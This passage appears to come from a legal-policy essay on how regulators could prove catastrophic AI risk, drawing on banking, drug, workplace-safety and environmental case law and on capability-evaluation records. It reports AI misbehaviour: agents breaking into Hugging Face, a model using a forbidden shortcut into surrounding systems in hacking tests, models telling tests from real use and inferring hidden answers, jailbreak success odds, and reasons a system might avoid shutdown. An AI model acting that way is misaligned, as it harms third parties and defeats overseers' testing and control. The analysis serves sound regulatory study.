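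A test of likely harm would exclude most of the frontier AI risks that worry lawmakers. A one-in-fifty chance each year of an attack that kills thousands of people is appalling, but the attack is not likely. The part of the rule about the insurance fund is a better model, because the agencies meant it to cover conduct that materially increases the probability that a bank will fail at the fund's expense. Their example is a bank with no adequate plan for raising cash in an emergency, which may not hurt the bank until a crisis comes. A similar AI law would require proof that skipping a safeguard had made a catastrophe materially more probable, even if it remained improbable.

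### Sound medicines that are legally "adulterated"

American drug law goes further than either bank regime because it lets a regulator act against a product that may have nothing wrong with it. Since 1962 the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has treated a medicine as adulterated if its maker's methods, facilities or controls don't conform to "current good manufacturing practice". Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations set minimum requirements for matters such as cleaning, written procedures, laboratory tests and records of every batch. In *John D. Copanos & Sons v. FDA* (1988), a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency does not have to show that drugs made in breach of these rules are contaminated. The government can seize such drugs or ask a court to stop production. It can also prosecute the company for a misdemeanour without proving that anyone meant to break the law.

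This strictness makes sense because a reliable manufacturing process protects patients from defects that testing the finished product can miss. Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a factory can test only a sample. If one tablet in a thousand is defective, a sample of 20 will contain a defective one only about 2% of the time, and the batch will pass the other 98%.

In the contested case *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), the government asked a federal court in New Jersey for an injunction against Barr, a generic drug maker that FDA inspectors had criticised. Much of the argument was about what a company must do when a laboratory result falls outside the limits set for the drug. Judge Alfred Wolin held that the company must investigate, and can't keep retesting until a sample passes and then release the batch. He granted part of the injunction.

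The government did not have to prove that Barr's pills had made anyone ill, but the case was still hard. Wolin complained that the regulations were vague enough to support plausible but conflicting readings, and he had to rely on expert witnesses and the industry's technical literature to decide what good practice required. Even a long rulebook leaves some of those decisions to experts. AI developers could face the same dispute about retesting. A company that reran a failed dangerous-capability evaluation until the model passed would need a good explanation for discarding the first result.

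### Stopping a trial before anyone takes the drug

The FDA can act on much weaker evidence when a company wants to test a new drug on people. The company must first send the agency its plan and safety data, and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend the trial. The FDA can impose a hold, for example, if the trial would expose its subjects to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk.

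In August 2009 the FDA put a hold on a trial in which Geron, a Californian company, planned to treat spinal injuries with cells derived from human embryos. Some of the animals in Geron's experiments had developed small cysts, but the company had not yet treated a patient. It ran another animal study, and the FDA lifted the hold the following July.

The FDA can impose a hold simply because it doesn't know enough about the risk, since a hold is not a punishment and involves no finding that the company was careless. Approval systems for hazardous chemical sites also treat missing information as a sufficient reason to stop. Under a similar power over AI, a regulator could have held back Pellworth's model because the company skipped ten days of testing and so left the risk unassessed. To fine Pellworth for carelessness, the regulator would have had to make a much longer argument about whether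 those days mattered.

Such a power would still need limits. A drug trial has identifiable subjects, and the FDA can weigh the danger to them against the severity of their disease. An AI model may put anyone at risk, and a regulator that can always ask for one more test could delay a release indefinitely. The FDA must explain a hold in writing within 30 days, and must reply within 30 days once the company has responded to every issue it raised. A law for AI would need deadlines at least as tight, because models go out of date quickly.

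### A general duty without a rulebook

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 has a "general duty clause" for hazards that no specific standard covers. It requires employers to keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The government doesn't have to show that anyone was injured, but it must prove that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause serious harm, and that a feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it.

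"Likely" is easier to prove here than under the new banking rule. In *National Realty v. OSHRC* (1973), the appeals court was willing to defer to the official view that a practice was dangerous unless serious harm would require a "freakish or utterly implausible" combination of circumstances. This is close to the British rule, which excludes trivial or fanciful risks.

The requirement that someone recognised the hazard would be easy to meet for some dangers of AI and impossible for others. In *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014), a case about a killer whale that had killed its trainer, the court treated the company's safety precautions as evidence that it knew the animals were dangerous. A regulator could similarly use a developer's safety framework that names biological weapons as evidence that the developer recognised that danger. The requirement would exclude dangers that nobody in the industry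 had thought of, which is a serious gap because AI keeps producing new dangers.

Proving that a feasible remedy exists would be even harder, because a longer test or a stricter filter may be affordable but do little to reduce the danger. The clause is also of little use against frontier developers because it protects only a company's own employees.

### What makes these cases provable?

Bank and drug regulators depend on machinery that legislatures built long before any particular case. Frontier AI has only parts of it.

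| What the regulator relies on | Banks and medicines | Frontier AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | Extensive, though often open to argument | American state laws leave most of the content to the developer; the EU's voluntary code is more detailed |
| Compulsory records | Client accounts, customer checks, factory batch records | Safety frameworks, reports on new models and certain incidents; the EU also requires technical documentation |
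| Routine inspection | Bank examiners and FDA inspectors | None by American states; Illinois requires yearly private audits from 2028; the European Commission can evaluate models but has no routine schedule |
| Licence or approval | Banks need a licence and new drugs need approval | None; New York and Illinois will require registration from January 2027 |

When records are compulsory, a missing one can still help the regulator. Starling had no record of ever testing its sanctions software, and the FCA could use that against it. In an ordinary negligence case, a missing record may leave the claimant without evidence. If the law required developers to log the date, model version and result of every safety evaluation, a missing entry would itself be a breach.

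Detailed rules are the hardest part to copy. The FDA could write manufacturing rules because chemists and engineers already understood much about how medicines go wrong. Nobody can yet write a comparable rulebook for keeping an AI model under control. The FCA's requirement on Starling suggests a way round this. The FCA found a weakness in one bank, imposed a narrow restriction until the bank fixed it, and counted violations of that restriction, all without having to define good practice for every bank.

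If an inspector found that Pellworth had cut short its biology test, a regulator with the FCA's power could bar the company from selling the model to new customers until the biologists had finished. A list of new accounts could then prove that Pellworth had breached the restriction. But the FCA could restrict Starling because the bank needed a licence, and it knew where to look because it had already reviewed the bank's controls. An American state attorney general has neither advantage under the new AI laws, and would have to get a comparable restriction from a court or negotiate one in a settlement.

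### Does this just punish paperwork?

The banking industry complains that officials in such regimes punish poor paperwork while the real dangers grow elsewhere. American Action Forum, a think tank that welcomed the new American rule, argues that the vagueness it replaced let supervisors treat technical violations and process shortcomings as unsafe practices. One commenter on the proposed rule told the agencies that a high percentage of examiners' findings concerned non-financial risks, and that bank staff were spending more and more time satisfying examiners. Banking Dive reported that the chief executive of the American Bankers Association praised the final rule for focusing attention on "material financial risks".

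Defenders of the older approach reply that bad procedures are an early warning of bad outcomes. The OCC and the FDIC rejected this argument, saying that commenters had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match the agencies' own experience. Both sides can cite the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. This could mean that examiners were distracted by minor faults, or that the faults were a good sign of trouble and nobody acted on them firmly enough. The review leaned towards the second view, since it criticised supervisors for not making the bank fix its problems quickly.

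How far the objection applies to AI depends on the record. If a developer's logs show that it had switched off the system that watches for dangerous requests, the safeguard itself failed and the logs are only the evidence. But a framework that lacks a required heading may be no less safe than one that has it. Many cases will fall between these two, because researchers don't yet know how much protection a given test provides. A law that punished every lapse equally would encourage developers to hire people to fill in forms, and might pull their best safety researchers off research.

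The new American banking rule deals with this problem by making likely harm part of the breach, but the likelihood of harm is what is so hard to establish for AI. The FCA mostly considers risk when it sets the fine. Its guidelines grade seriousness from level 1 to level 5, and for a large firm each level corresponds to a percentage of the relevant revenue, starting at zero. The FCA put Starling at level 4, partly because the bank's failings had created a significant risk of financial crime. A harmless clerical error would belong near the bottom of the scale. Roughly grading a risk after proving a breach from the records is much easier than proving that a disaster was likely.

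It also leaves much to the regulator's judgement. Level 4 would have given a figure of about £168 million for Starling, which the FCA judged disproportionate and reduced to £40 million before the settlement discount. It explained only that it had considered previous cases. The first regulator to fine an AI developer in this way will have no previous cases to use as a guide.

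## How can a disputed catastrophic risk be shown to be real?

A regulator enforcing a general duty of care over AI would have to prove the danger itself, whereas bank and drug regulators can often win by proving that a company broke a detailed rule. In a British prosecution, the AI regulator would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was material, meaning neither trivial nor fanciful.

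That standard applies to the existence of the risk, not to the harm. If someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, a jury can be sure that the act was dangerous even though the gun probably would not have fired. With AI, experts disagree about how likely the harm is, and for some dangers about whether it is possible at all.

### The headmaster and the playground steps

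In *Regina v Porter* (2008) the Court of Appeal quashed a headmaster's conviction under section 3 of the 1974 Act because there was no evidence of a real risk. A three-year-old boy at his private school had fallen from a flight of steps between two playgrounds in July 2004, hurt his head, and died after catching MRSA in hospital. A jury had convicted the headmaster, Porter, of exposing the boy to the risk of falling.

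Lord Justice Moses said that no single test separates real risks from hypothetical ones, but that a jury must consider certain facts, none of them decisive. Here they all favoured Porter. Estates Gazette reports that many children had used the steps unsupervised during his 29 years as headmaster without a recorded accident. The steps were well built, and the prosecution did not suggest a better design. Children could also jump from walls, a raised bed and a fire escape, none of which had caused a problem or worried a parent or teacher. Moses added that small children slipping or jumping is part of everyday life.

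Most of these facts would count against Pellworth. A regulator could argue that completing the ten skipped days of testing would have been the better design, and people in the industry have been warning about biological weapons for years. But Pellworth would rely heavily on the fact that no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe.

A clean safety record is stronger evidence the longer it is. If children used Porter's steps on 190 days a year, they did so for about 5,500 days without a recorded accident, so the daily chance of one was probably below about 1 in 1,800. Powerful chatbots have been widely available for only four years. If they carried a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be a 66% chance that none had happened so far, and with a 1% yearly chance, that would rise to 96%. A court can therefore infer very little from four years without a catastrophe, especially as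 today's models can do far more than those of 2022.

The Court of Appeal has also refused to treat a clean safety record as decisive when conditions have changed. In May 2009 a lorry killed Mary Whiting on a pedestrian crossing at Luton Airport. C-T Aviation, the firm that had designed the crossing, said that there had been a crossing on the road for many years without incident and that traffic was light and slow. But the firm had recently changed the layout. The new crossing was narrower than the minimum for a public zebra crossing, it had no give-way lines, and a wide gap in the railings let pedestrians step out where a waiting lorry driver might not see them.

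In *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015), the Court of Appeal upheld the firm's conviction. The firm had argued that society tolerates the everyday risk of crossing a road. The court replied that the steps in *Porter* were unremarkable and had stood for years, whereas the firm's crossing was a new design with particular faults. It also saw merit in the prosecution's warning that excusing a risk because similar risks exist elsewhere could lead to a "race to the bottom". A newly released AI model is more like the redesigned crossing than the old steps.

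The prosecution's own experts disagreed about several features of the crossing, but the court still thought the jury should decide, so disagreement among experts doesn't automatically end a case. It may keep HSE from bringing a prosecution, though, because HSE's *Evidential stage* allows officials to prosecute only if a conviction is more likely than not. If several respected scientists were ready to testify that a danger was imaginary, HSE might well decide it could not make a jury sure.

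### Dangers that are not obvious

A developer might also say that nobody could have foreseen the danger. In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), the case of the boy crushed by an electric gate, the Court of Appeal held that foreseeability was irrelevant to whether a risk existed. It said that a risk is a present potential danger whether or not anyone has noticed it. The court qualified this two years later, in joined appeals by Tangerine Confectionery and the waste company Veolia.

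A Tangerine employee died while trying to unblock a sweet-making machine. The company argued that it had told him to isolate the machine before entering it, and that he had inexplicably failed to do so. In Veolia's case, two men were collecting litter beside a dual carriageway when a lorry hit their van from behind and drove it into one of them, killing him. Veolia blamed bad driving. *Sweet tangerine* (McManus and Balysz, 2011) gives the fines as £300,000 for Tangerine and £225,000 for Veolia.

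Both appeals failed. Lord Justice Hughes accepted that a jury deciding whether a material risk existed should consider whether some danger or injury was foreseeable. But the company need only have been able to foresee the general danger, such as a machine crushing a worker or a vehicle hitting one, not the exact sequence of events. Veal's *Controlled risks* quotes Hughes as saying that employers must "think deliberately about things which are not obvious".

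A regulator would therefore not have to show that Pellworth could have predicted which pathogen a terrorist would choose, or which hospital an AI agent would attack. Pellworth also could not defend itself by saying it had never looked for the danger. The ruling would protect a developer only if nobody could reasonably have thought of that kind of danger. Developers cannot use that defence for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, because they discuss all three at length in their safety frameworks.

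### Asbestos, an invisible danger

Asbestos is a useful comparison because exposure leaves no visible injury and any disease appears years later. In February 2007 Willmott Dixon was the main contractor refurbishing a Marks & Spencer store in Bournemouth. According to SHP's *Retailer "unapologetic" after £1m asbestos-risk fine* (2011), the company failed to prevent the possibility that its workers would disturb asbestos in areas that had not been extensively surveyed. The judge fined it £50,000. LCCSA's *R v Willmott Dixon Construction Ltd* (2012) records that the Court of Appeal thought the trial judge was right to let the jury decide whether there was a material risk. That helps a prosecutor bring a case about an invisible danger to a jury, but it doesn't establish how large the danger has to be.

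A later case included a numerical estimate of the risk. In 2012 Squibb, a demolition firm, knocked down parts of a London school without properly checking an asbestos survey. It admitted that its workers had faced a risk, but claimed it had done everything reasonably practicable. The jury disagreed, and the judge fined Squibb £400,000 after treating the likelihood of a fatal disease as medium. Squibb's expert had estimated that the same exposure would kill about 90 people in every 100,000. The prosecution offered no estimate of its own.

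In *R. v. Squibb Group Ltd* (2019), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction but cut the fine to £190,000. The court said that the likelihood of disease was a scientific question, which the judge should not have answered by impression. The expert had admitted that his figure was very rough, but it was the best evidence available and indicated a low likelihood.

This ruling concerned the fine, and because Squibb had conceded the risk, nobody had to decide whether 1 in 1,100 was material. But it shows the danger for a regulator in saying that an AI risk is too uncertain to estimate. The developer's expert will produce a figure anyway, and if the regulator has none, the court may well accept that figure.

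### How American courts have handled unsettled science

American courts faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Reserve Mining's iron ore plant at Silver Bay, Minnesota, poured about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior and released dust into the air. The federal government and three states sued, arguing that the waste contained fibres much like those that cause cancer in asbestos workers. The judge heard more than 100 witnesses over 139 days and appointed some experts of his own. In *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* (1974), he found a serious hazard to health, although he said nobody could yet measure it, partly because such diseases take 15 to 20 years to develop. He ordered the discharges to stop immediately, which closed the plant.

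The Eighth Circuit appeal judges suspended his order two days later. In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), they found that the evidence showed no harm so far and no imminent danger, and they would not say that harm was more likely than not. They still upheld an injunction because the potential threat was grave enough to justify precautions. Reserve got a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land, which it expected to cost about $243 million. It had to start reducing the dust at once because the evidence of danger from the air was stronger than the evidence about the water.

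This is a promising precedent for a regulator that wants to restrain a developer before anyone is hurt, because the court matched the remedy to the strength of the evidence. But the regulator would have to find a law that protects the public from such a threat. Reserve had also broken specific pollution rules, which gave the judges a second reason to act. In 1976 another judge fined the company more than $800,000 for violating its state permits, and the government never had to prove that Reserve had been careless about cancer.

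In the same period, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let it restrict additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers said that this required proof of actual harm, which was hard to find because people also absorb lead from food and old paint. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. It held that the EPA could act on a significant risk, and could treat the lead from cars as an addition to the lead people absorbed from other sources. It also held that a small chance of a great harm can be as dangerous as a large chance of a small one.

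The reasoning about multiple sources would be useful against a developer who says terrorists can learn the same things from textbooks. If the model adds materially to a danger, it shouldn't matter that the danger has other sources.

The Supreme Court was more demanding in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the permitted concentration from ten parts per million to one, although most of its evidence of leukaemia came from much higher exposures. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of four of the nine justices, said that before lowering the limit, the agency had to show that workers at the existing limit more likely than not faced a significant risk.

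Stevens gave two examples to show what he meant by "significant". If a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left the agency to judge the enormous range of risks in between, and allowed it to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that workers would bear the burden of scientific uncertainty.

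The agency's case was weak because it inferred the risk of light exposures from evidence about heavy ones. For AI, that weakness may matter more than the figures. A regulator would make a similar leap if it used forecasts about much more powerful future systems to condemn a model on sale today.

Stevens's figures also describe one exposed person's chance of dying, which is a poor measure of a catastrophe. Suppose a model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 Americans. If that risk is spread evenly across 340 million people, each person's chance of dying in such an attack is about three in a billion a year, which looks negligible. But few people would call a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths trivial. SB 53 avoids this problem because it defines catastrophic risk by the size of the incident.

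In *Ethyl* and *Benzene*, the courts reviewed whether an agency had enough support for an industry-wide rule. They did not decide whether any company had breached a duty. *Reserve Mining* is closer to a case against an AI developer because it involved one company, but an injunction deals with future conduct, and the court did not need to find Reserve at fault.

### Cyberattacks by AI agents

Cyberattack would be the easiest of the main catastrophic AI risks to prove. Destructive attacks already happen without AI, so a regulator would have to prove only what AI adds. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military, caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

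There is good evidence that AI gives attackers some help. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had got into a few of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. The report appeared in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

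A jury would be unlikely to call the risk fanciful, but a developer could fairly dispute its size. Nobody died in either attack, and in the spying campaign people still chose the targets and Claude sometimes invented results. Defenders also use the same models to find and repair flaws, and the international report did not predict whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. It would be harder to establish whether a particular safeguard would have reduced the risk.

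### Help with biological weapons

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo provides evidence for both sides of the dispute over biological weapons. In the 1990s it tried and failed to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, before it killed commuters with the nerve agent sarin. The case shows that some people have wanted to commit mass murder with biological weapons, and that it was difficult even for a group with money and trained scientists.

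The international report says that AI models can give expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 specialists to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The specialists thought that safeguards on models, together with checks on orders for synthetic DNA, could lower the chance to about 0.4%.

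That is close to what a regulator needs, since it estimates both the risk and the value of precautions. But the figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they cover all AI models together, so a prosecutor would still have to show what Pellworth's model contributed. Pellworth could also cite *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices, which found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of laboratory tasks. The regulator would answer that the models in the trial are now out of date, and that a skilled biologist might benefit even if a novice does not.

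A court could reasonably decide either way on this evidence. A British jury would find a material risk if it accepted the specialists' estimates, but it might not be sure the risk was material if it thought practical laboratory skill was the real obstacle.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The international report judged in February that existing systems could not yet operate this way, though they were getting better at working on their own. It also found that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable.

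The case for the danger is partly theoretical. A capable system with almost any goal may have reason to avoid being switched off, and developers can't yet reliably check what goals a model has learned. The Hugging Face attack made the theory harder to dismiss, but agents that break into one company are a long way from a system that nobody can stop. Much of the other evidence comes from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour.

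A careful regulator would try to prove a narrower claim, such as that a developer's agents were likely to exceed their instructions and damage other people's computers. Harm of this kind has already occurred. Proving that a model on sale today might permanently escape human control would be much harder and may not be necessary.

### What are surveys and personal estimates worth?

Surveys show that concern about AI is common among specialists, but they don't measure the danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than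 the broader one, so a defence lawyer could use the inconsistency to challenge anyone who relied on either figure. The response rate was only about 15%.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) compared the forecasts of specialists with those of "superforecasters", people who have a record of accurate predictions. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion and prizes for persuasive arguments did little to narrow the gap. Even the lower figure, about 1 in 260, is too high to dismiss as fanciful. A prosecutor could use these figures to show that serious people on both sides see some risk, but they wouldn't help to prove that Pellworth's March release was dangerous.

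Individual estimates are even weaker evidence. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. His opinion is well informed, but it does not come from a calculation that others could check. American federal judges must exclude expert opinion that lacks a reliable method, and California's judges exclude speculation, so a jury might never hear the figure as proof of the risk's size.

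Hubinger's opinion could still help to prove that people at Anthropic recognised the danger. Federal rules generally allow a court to use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerns the employee's job, while California usually requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company. Anthropic's lawyers would point out that Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. In a case about a current model, that judgment would probably matter more than the 10% figure.

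### The sceptic's argument and the reply

A developer's barrister would argue that the jury can't be sure the risk was real, because AI has never caused a catastrophe, nobody has measured how often one might occur, and the experts disagree.

This argument is strong against a criminal charge based on permanent loss of control, where experts disagree about whether current models could cause the harm at all, but weak against one based on cyberattacks, which have precedents. It also gives too much weight to expert disagreement. Two experts whose estimates of a risk differ by a factor of a hundred may disagree about which precautions are justified, but both think the harm is possible. The barrister needs an expert who will say that the harm could not happen in the way the regulator alleges.

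The usual reply is that the worse the harm, the less likely it has to be before a company should act. That is right when a court decides which precautions are reasonable, as in Learned Hand's formula, and it also fits American statutes that use the word "endanger", as *Ethyl* shows.

Severity is less helpful in proving a material risk in Britain. A catastrophic risk cannot be trivial, but it can be fanciful, and imagining a larger disaster doesn't make it more plausible. If severity could make up for any lack of probability, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth would count as eight expected deaths, and prosecutors could charge almost any laboratory. The regulator should therefore first have to show how the harm could happen, with evidence that the model has the necessary capability and that its safeguards might fail. Severity can then help determine how much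 the developer should have done.

Regulators can also quote the developers. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A company whose chief executive signed it would struggle to persuade a jury that the risk is imaginary. But the company could argue that the statement referred to future systems, and sceptics have long suspected that talk of extinction also makes a company's products sound impressive.

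## What can records of dangerous-capability tests prove?

To prove that the model Pellworth released in March was dangerous, a regulator will start with Pellworth's own test results, because a chief executive's warning about extinction is poor evidence about any particular model.

### What an evaluation record contains

A useful record identifies the task, the exact version of the model, the prompts and tools that testers gave it, the score, the threshold the developer compared it with, and the decision the developer then took. Much of this appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that the company published with its new model on 3 September. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon:

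| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI took most of the thresholds from the scores of human experts. On the virology test, for example, the threshold was 31%, and about four-fifths of the 36 specialists who took the test scored lower.

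The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a low score may reflect refusals more than ignorance. On the practical test Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and passed the threshold only because OpenAI also gave it credit for 16 that it had declined to answer, which raised its score to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refusals out of its calculations. By that method Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. If a prosecutor quoted the 90% figure without explaining how it was calculated, the defence's expert could use the omission against the prosecution.

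A score's value as evidence also depends on which version of the model was tested. OpenAI ran some of its tests on a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse requests. Scores from those tests are good evidence of what the underlying model can do, but customers never had access to that version.

OpenAI also revised the published card on three dates in September. One revision was partly to correct its scores on a health test, which OpenAI found it had set up wrongly. A case about the decision to launch would depend on the figures managers had when they made it, so a regulator would need the dated internal record as well as the published card.

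### From a score to a breach

To prove a breach of a duty of care, a regulator has to add several other conclusions to a score:

| Conclusion | What the evaluation record contributes |
|---|---|
| The model can do the dangerous thing | A lot, if the test resembles the real task |
| Its safeguards might not stop it | Something, if the developer tested the safeguards too |
| Someone, or the model itself, might do it | Almost nothing about people, and sometimes a good deal about the model |
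| Serious harm could follow | Very little |
| The developer failed to respond reasonably | What the developer knew, when it knew, and what it did next |

The regulator has to prove, as facts, what the model could do and how the developer responded. It needs to show only a real possibility that the safeguards would fail, that an attacker would misuse the model and that harm would result, since the case is about exposing people to a risk.

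For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The evidence of capability is strong because OpenAI's experts had Astra attack real software in a laboratory. They supervised it but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, though the experts found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a protected operating system within 12 hours. These tests closely resemble what a criminal might do, so they require less inference than a virology quiz, which is very different from making a weapon.

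Even so, a defence lawyer could point out that Irregular, a security company, saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. Irregular did find that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The court would have to find out what OpenAI and Irregular each meant by "hardened".

Developers often test capability with the safeguards switched off, so a regulator needs separate evidence about the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the refusals and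 can suspend accounts.

A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not spotted earlier, involving its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous material. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that a safeguard was running, as well as the results of tests on it.

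A capability test can show how a model behaves when it has a chance to misbehave, but not how many people want to attack a power grid. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left a forbidden shortcut into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to use the shortcut in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. Those results would help a regulator argue that Sol might cause harm without a malicious user, and help OpenAI resist the same argument about Astra.

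OpenAI planned its safeguards around scenarios that include a major intrusion into the international financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. This makes it hard for the company to say that it never thought of those scenarios, which bears on whether a risk is material, but it doesn't prove that any of them is plausible.

The evidence about OpenAI's response mostly favours OpenAI. On 7 August, the day after it concluded that Astra might be Critical, it announced that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, delayed parts of the release, and at first limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Experts would have to judge whether four weeks of these measures was enough. If OpenAI had recorded the same scores and changed nothing, the record would be very damaging,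 because it would prove that the company had a specific warning.

### Does "we cannot rule it out" admit a risk?

OpenAI first wrote, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. Three and a half weeks later, it decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. A regulator might want to quote the August statement as an admission that the danger was real.

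Taken literally, a developer's statement that it can't rule out a danger is a very small admission, because people can't rule out many things that are almost certainly false. Its value as evidence depends on why the developer couldn't rule the danger out. If the model did well on difficult tests, the developer has evidence of danger. A developer that tested too little to know has admitted ignorance, which may be a failing but does not show that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's reason in August was the model's strong performance, so its statement was stronger evidence of danger than the wording alone suggests.

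OpenAI's biology decision is weaker evidence. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it "precautionarily" as High, the level below Critical. But OpenAI thought two of those three tests might be saturated, meaning models now do so well on them that the results are no longer very informative. It added that laboratory studies with human volunteers might eventually change its mind.

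Anthropic's decisions about biological and chemical risks show that the wording of a record can affect what it proves. A model with what Anthropic calls CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", which is a finding of fact. For Claude Opus 5, it wrote that it would "treat the model as having" them, and it used similar words for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released with the same protections. That wording records a decision about precautions and leaves open whether the models have the capabilities. Similarly, according to its *System card* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people acquire such weapons.

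A precautionary classification should count as proof that the developer recognised the danger and took it seriously, but not that the model has the capability. It would defeat a claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger, and would make it harder for the developer to call the risk fanciful. A British jury that had only the classification would have a weak basis for being sure that a material risk existed.

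The classification is probably most useful for proving what the developer should have done. Exolum's policy on suspected leaks showed that the company knew which precautions to take. A developer would be in a similar position if it classified a model as High and then released it without the safeguards its own rules require at that level.

If a court treated "cannot rule out" as a confession, lawyers would tell developers to stop writing it, and perhaps to stop running tests that might lead them to write it. American evidence law deals with a related problem after accidents. Under federal Rule 407 and a similar California rule, a claimant generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been negligent, because otherwise companies might put off the repairs. Neither rule seems to cover a classification made before anything has gone wrong. As a sensible compromise,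 a legislature could extend the protection to the classification while leaving the test results available to the regulator.

### Why a low score doesn't clear the developer

OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what its models can do. A tester who finds better prompts, adds software tools or gives the model more time may get a much higher score. Experts call this work elicitation, and a developer that does it badly can get a reassuring result even if its model is unsafe.

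Some low scores are hard to explain. On a protein-design test that OpenAI has since retired, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored zero, even though Astra is generally more capable. A version of Astra that doesn't refuse also scored zero, which suggests that refusals weren't the reason. OpenAI had also found that some intermediate versions could infer part of the information hidden from them because the name of a setting included "single_true". A court would want to know much more about such a test before relying on the result.

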